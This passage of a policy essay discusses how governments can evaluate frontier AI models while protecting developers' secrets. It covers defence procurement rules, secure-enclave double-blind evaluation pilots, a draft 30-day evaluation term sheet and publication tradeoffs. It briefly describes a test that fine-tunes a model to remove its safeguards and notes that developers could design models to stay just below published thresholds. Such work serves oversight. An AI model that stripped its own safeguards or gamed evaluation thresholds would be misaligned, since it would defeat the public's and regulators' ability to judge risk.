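Criminal penalties deter officials from selling or leaking secrets, but they do not stop a foreign intelligence service or a careless employee. The Trade Secrets Act's maximum of one year in prison also looks small compared with the value of a frontier model's weights. Penalties are a reasonable main protection for documents, but weights also need physical and technical barriers.

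The FDA's version of the offence would be the better one to copy, because it also covers outside experts and the use of a secret. That would matter if an evaluator left to work for one developer and could use what they remembered about how another had trained its model.

Defence procurement has more detailed rules, because the Pentagon often holds one company's software and needs another company to work with that software. The 2025 DFARS clause *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software*, part of the defence supplement to federal purchasing rules, gives the government only "restricted rights" in non-commercial software that a contractor developed entirely at its own expense. The government may run the program on one computer at a time and make a reasonable number of copies for purposes such as backup. It may pass the program to another agency only if it destroys its own copies and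 tells the owner.

An outside company that receives such software normally has to sign a standard agreement or work under a contract with similar terms. DFARS's *Use and nondisclosure agreement* requires the recipient to:

- use the software only for the named contract
- tell the owner promptly what it received, when, where and from which office
- refrain from reverse engineering the software
- destroy all copies within 30 days of the agreement's end date and tell the owner that it has done so

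The owner may sue the recipient directly for a breach. This is an advantage over an agreement that only the agency can enforce, because the agency may be reluctant to sue a contractor it depends on. To prevent conflicts of interest, DFARS's *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2025) bars a company that advises the government on a programme from using the software to compete for any contract. It also requires the company to bind its employees to secrecy before they see the material.

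These terms would need three changes for AI models. First, the definition of software mentions source code and algorithms but not weights, and it excludes databases. A developer and an agency could disagree about whether it covers weights, so a contract should name them. Second, large models run on many chips at once, so a list of approved machines would make more sense than a limit of one computer. Third, the ban on reverse engineering could prevent evaluators from studying a model's internal workings, which may be why they needed the weights.

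Another limit is that restricted rights do not apply to commercial software, which includes software that a company has offered to the public. DFARS's *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights* gives the government only the rights in the licence for such software. The government may not require technical information that the seller does not customarily give the public. Most frontier models are probably commercial under this definition. A defence buyer that wants training records or test results would therefore have to negotiate for them, which weakens the case for relying on customers to examine models.

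Since February 2026, DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* has replaced the codified text of these rules for contracting officers, but it keeps restricted rights and the use of nondisclosure agreements.

### Privilege, notice and limits on use

A banking law lets a bank show an examiner its lawyers' advice without losing privilege against anyone else, but frontier AI developers have no equivalent. Congress would have to pass a law to give them the same protection, because a contract between an agency and a developer would not bind an injured customer who later sued.

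Such a law would take little away from outsiders, who had no right to the advice anyway. But developers might send every unfavorable test result through their lawyers and call it privileged. Privilege protects legal advice, not the underlying facts, so evaluators should always be able to get the test results.

Federal agencies must already notify a company before disclosing its confidential information. The FDA's notice period of five working days would suit a short public summary of an evaluation. Officials should be able to skip the wait if they need to warn people about an immediate danger. Before the agency receives anything from a company, it should also state which findings it intends to publish, as *Argus Leader* and *Monsanto* suggest.

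Limits on how regulators can use the information they obtain are the hardest to get right. A developer that expects a fine for every fault in its records may keep worse records. But bank supervisors could hardly have dealt with JPMorgan's losses if they had promised not to act on what they found. Complete immunity would also let a developer escape punishment by handing over the evidence. A sensible compromise would protect a developer from fines over hazards it reported promptly, but not over those it concealed.

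Limits on how the government may use a model matter more for AI than for aircraft or bank models, because the NSA may have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into networks. Executive Order 14409 does not define its limits on use, while European law requires officials to delete material they no longer need for its original purpose. An American agreement could similarly restrict evaluators to judging the model's risks and helping defenders prepare for them. An agency that wanted to use the model in its operations would then have to buy it.

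### Tests in which neither side reveals its secrets

Evaluators have usually had to risk exposing either their own questions, by testing through an API, or the developer's weights, by running the model on their own machines. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposed solutions protect only the developer. Some use cryptography to prove an audit's result without revealing the model, but they assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

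A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company running the computer cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe how a test would work:

1. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
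3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code that scores the answers.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. If some of the code is secret, a program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

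Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the chip's secret keys leaked, or the manufacturer and the cloud provider worked together to cheat, the protection would fail.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, has begun to study such methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes free software for this purpose. The two will use OpenMined's PySyft program to run evaluations in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. The centre does not appear to have published any results yet.

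OpenMined had already run a small trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's institute. The trial used public material in place of real secrets, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model was GPT-2, which was already years old, and the test data were five rows from a public set of biology questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and the computation took only 71 seconds of that. The evaluator could not see the weights but could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

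In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's answers either. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content.

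The pilot showed that two organisations would entrust real secrets to this arrangement, but it did not remove the need to trust Google. The company owned the model and the cloud service, and its systems signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of Google's code was too difficult to convert into a form that the evaluators could inspect. AVERI knew and accepted this. A government testing a model from a developer it distrusted should probably insist on another company's cloud and an independent check of the report.

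### What works at the scale of frontier models

Google's pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model that ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Much larger models would not fit. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

It would therefore need at least 13 such chips, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues leave this for future work. The earlier trial's report also warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model's design. Speed is a smaller problem, since the enclave adds less than 5 per cent to the computing work. Most of the delay comes from legal agreements and code review.

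Commercial services may solve the problem of size first. OpenAI began testing "Private Inference" with a small group of business customers in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The service runs OpenAI's most powerful models on customers' data in isolated hardware, and OpenAI cannot read the data. An evaluator could in principle use a service like this to ask questions that the developer cannot see. But it would probably get the ordinary version of the model, with its safeguards on, and could not examine the model's internal workings.

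Enclaves can also give false confidence. The chip's certificate identifies the code that is running, but that code may still have a fault that leaks data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using those secrets. A service that passes prompts to many AI providers then disconnected three of them, one of which apparently ran only on enclaves.

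Enclaves work well for tests that have a fixed list of questions and automatic scoring. A cyber test in which the model uses many tools for hours is harder to run in one, because the enclave has to block most outside connections. Human testers who write each question after reading the last answer would also need a protected way to see the answers.

Other methods are at an earlier stage. Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), held in May, also discussed rerunning a developer's computations to check them and monitoring its machines with physical sensors.

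### Terms for a 30-day evaluation

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 31 March and lets government evaluators start on 1 March. The evaluators want to use the model through an API, read documents at the developer's office and run one test that needs the weights. In that test, they would train the model further on examples of harmful answers to see how easily someone who stole the weights could remove its safeguards.

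The executive order leaves most of the terms open. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to scrutinise them before taking part. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) recommends checking the permitted uses, the protection against dishonest insiders, and how long the access lasts. An agreement might include these terms:

| Subject | Draft term | Source |
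|---|---|---|
| Identifying the model | Before 1 March, the developer sends an index of the exact weights, instructions and filters, with a fingerprint of the weights. It reports any later change within two working days. | Aviation |
| API access, 1–30 March | Evaluators may use the planned version and one with its safeguards removed. The developer stores no questions or answers. Evaluators do not send classified questions. | Existing AI testing agreements and practice |
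| Documents, 8–12 March | Four evaluators read the training records and a list of all safety tests at the developer's office. They take notes but no copies. The developer preserves what they read for five years. | Aviation and banking; the duty to preserve is new |
| Legal advice | The developer may withhold its lawyers' advice but must supply the facts and test results behind it. | A substitute for the banking law on privilege |
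| Weights, 15–19 March | The test runs in an enclave on named machines, with code that both sides have approved. Only the agreed results leave. Both sides confirm the destruction of every copy, including the retrained one. | Enclave trials and defence procurement |
| Outside experts | They may not use what they learn to compete with the developer. They destroy their notes within 30 days of the end, and the developer may sue them for a breach. | Defence procurement |
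| Use of the evidence | Agencies may use it only to judge the model's risks and protect systems against them. Concealed hazards and evidence of crime are exceptions. | Executive Order 14409, EU law and defence procurement |
| Safety of the tests | Internet access is off unless a test needs it. Staff monitor cyber tests as they run and stop any that go beyond the plan. | Britain's AI Security Institute |
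| Publication | The agency publishes a summary by 30 April. The developer has five working days to object to confidential details but cannot veto the conclusions. | Medical devices |

The safety term exists because evaluators can also cause harm. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its tests affected real people. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of them around the start of October.

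The test that needs the weights, which measures how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards, is likely to cause the most trouble. If the model is too large for an enclave, the evaluators could run this test on the developer's own machines, so the weights would not have to move. The evaluators would lose little, because the test does not depend on secret questions. They should use their classified questions only in a government facility or a working enclave.

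Thirty days would allow little more than a limited audit, even if the developer supplied its settings for further training on the first day. The summary should list anything the evaluators requested but did not receive.

### What secrecy costs outsiders

Protecting a developer's secrets well can leave outsiders with very little evidence. A passenger group, supported by independent safety experts, sued for the FAA's file on the redesigned 737 MAX, but the court let the agency keep most of it secret. Outsiders know even less about how the American government evaluates AI models. Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House's testing framework had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed.

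Britain has shown that an evaluator can publish useful findings quickly without giving away the model. According to CEPA, a think tank, Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week of getting access. The institute warned that the model could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure, and readers could understand this warning without seeing the model's weights or the test questions.

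An American agency could publish its criteria for choosing models, the versions it tested, the kinds of access it had and its main conclusions. It could withhold the weights, the training methods and the test questions it still uses. The FDA similarly publishes a summary of the evidence for a high-risk device and keeps the full application confidential. If the agency had to remove evidence that affected its conclusions, it should say so, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic.

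If the agency publishes a threshold, a developer could design its model to stay just below it, and a detailed public account of a fault could help attackers. The agency could instead publish a general description of the threshold, keep the exact scores secret, and withhold details of a fault until the developer has fixed it. Tech Policy Press's proposal for a simple public screen followed by classified tests would remove much of the risk that developers design to the threshold.

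Secrecy should also have an end date. The FDA's confidentiality markings expire after ten years, and defence contractors that share development costs with the government normally keep exclusive commercial rights to their software for five years. AI methods go out of date faster than most aircraft parts or medical devices, so two or three years might be enough for many evaluation records. Model weights, and any instructions for building weapons, would need longer protection. But an agency could publish most of its test questions once it had replaced them, so that outside researchers could check whether the tests had measured what officials thought they did.
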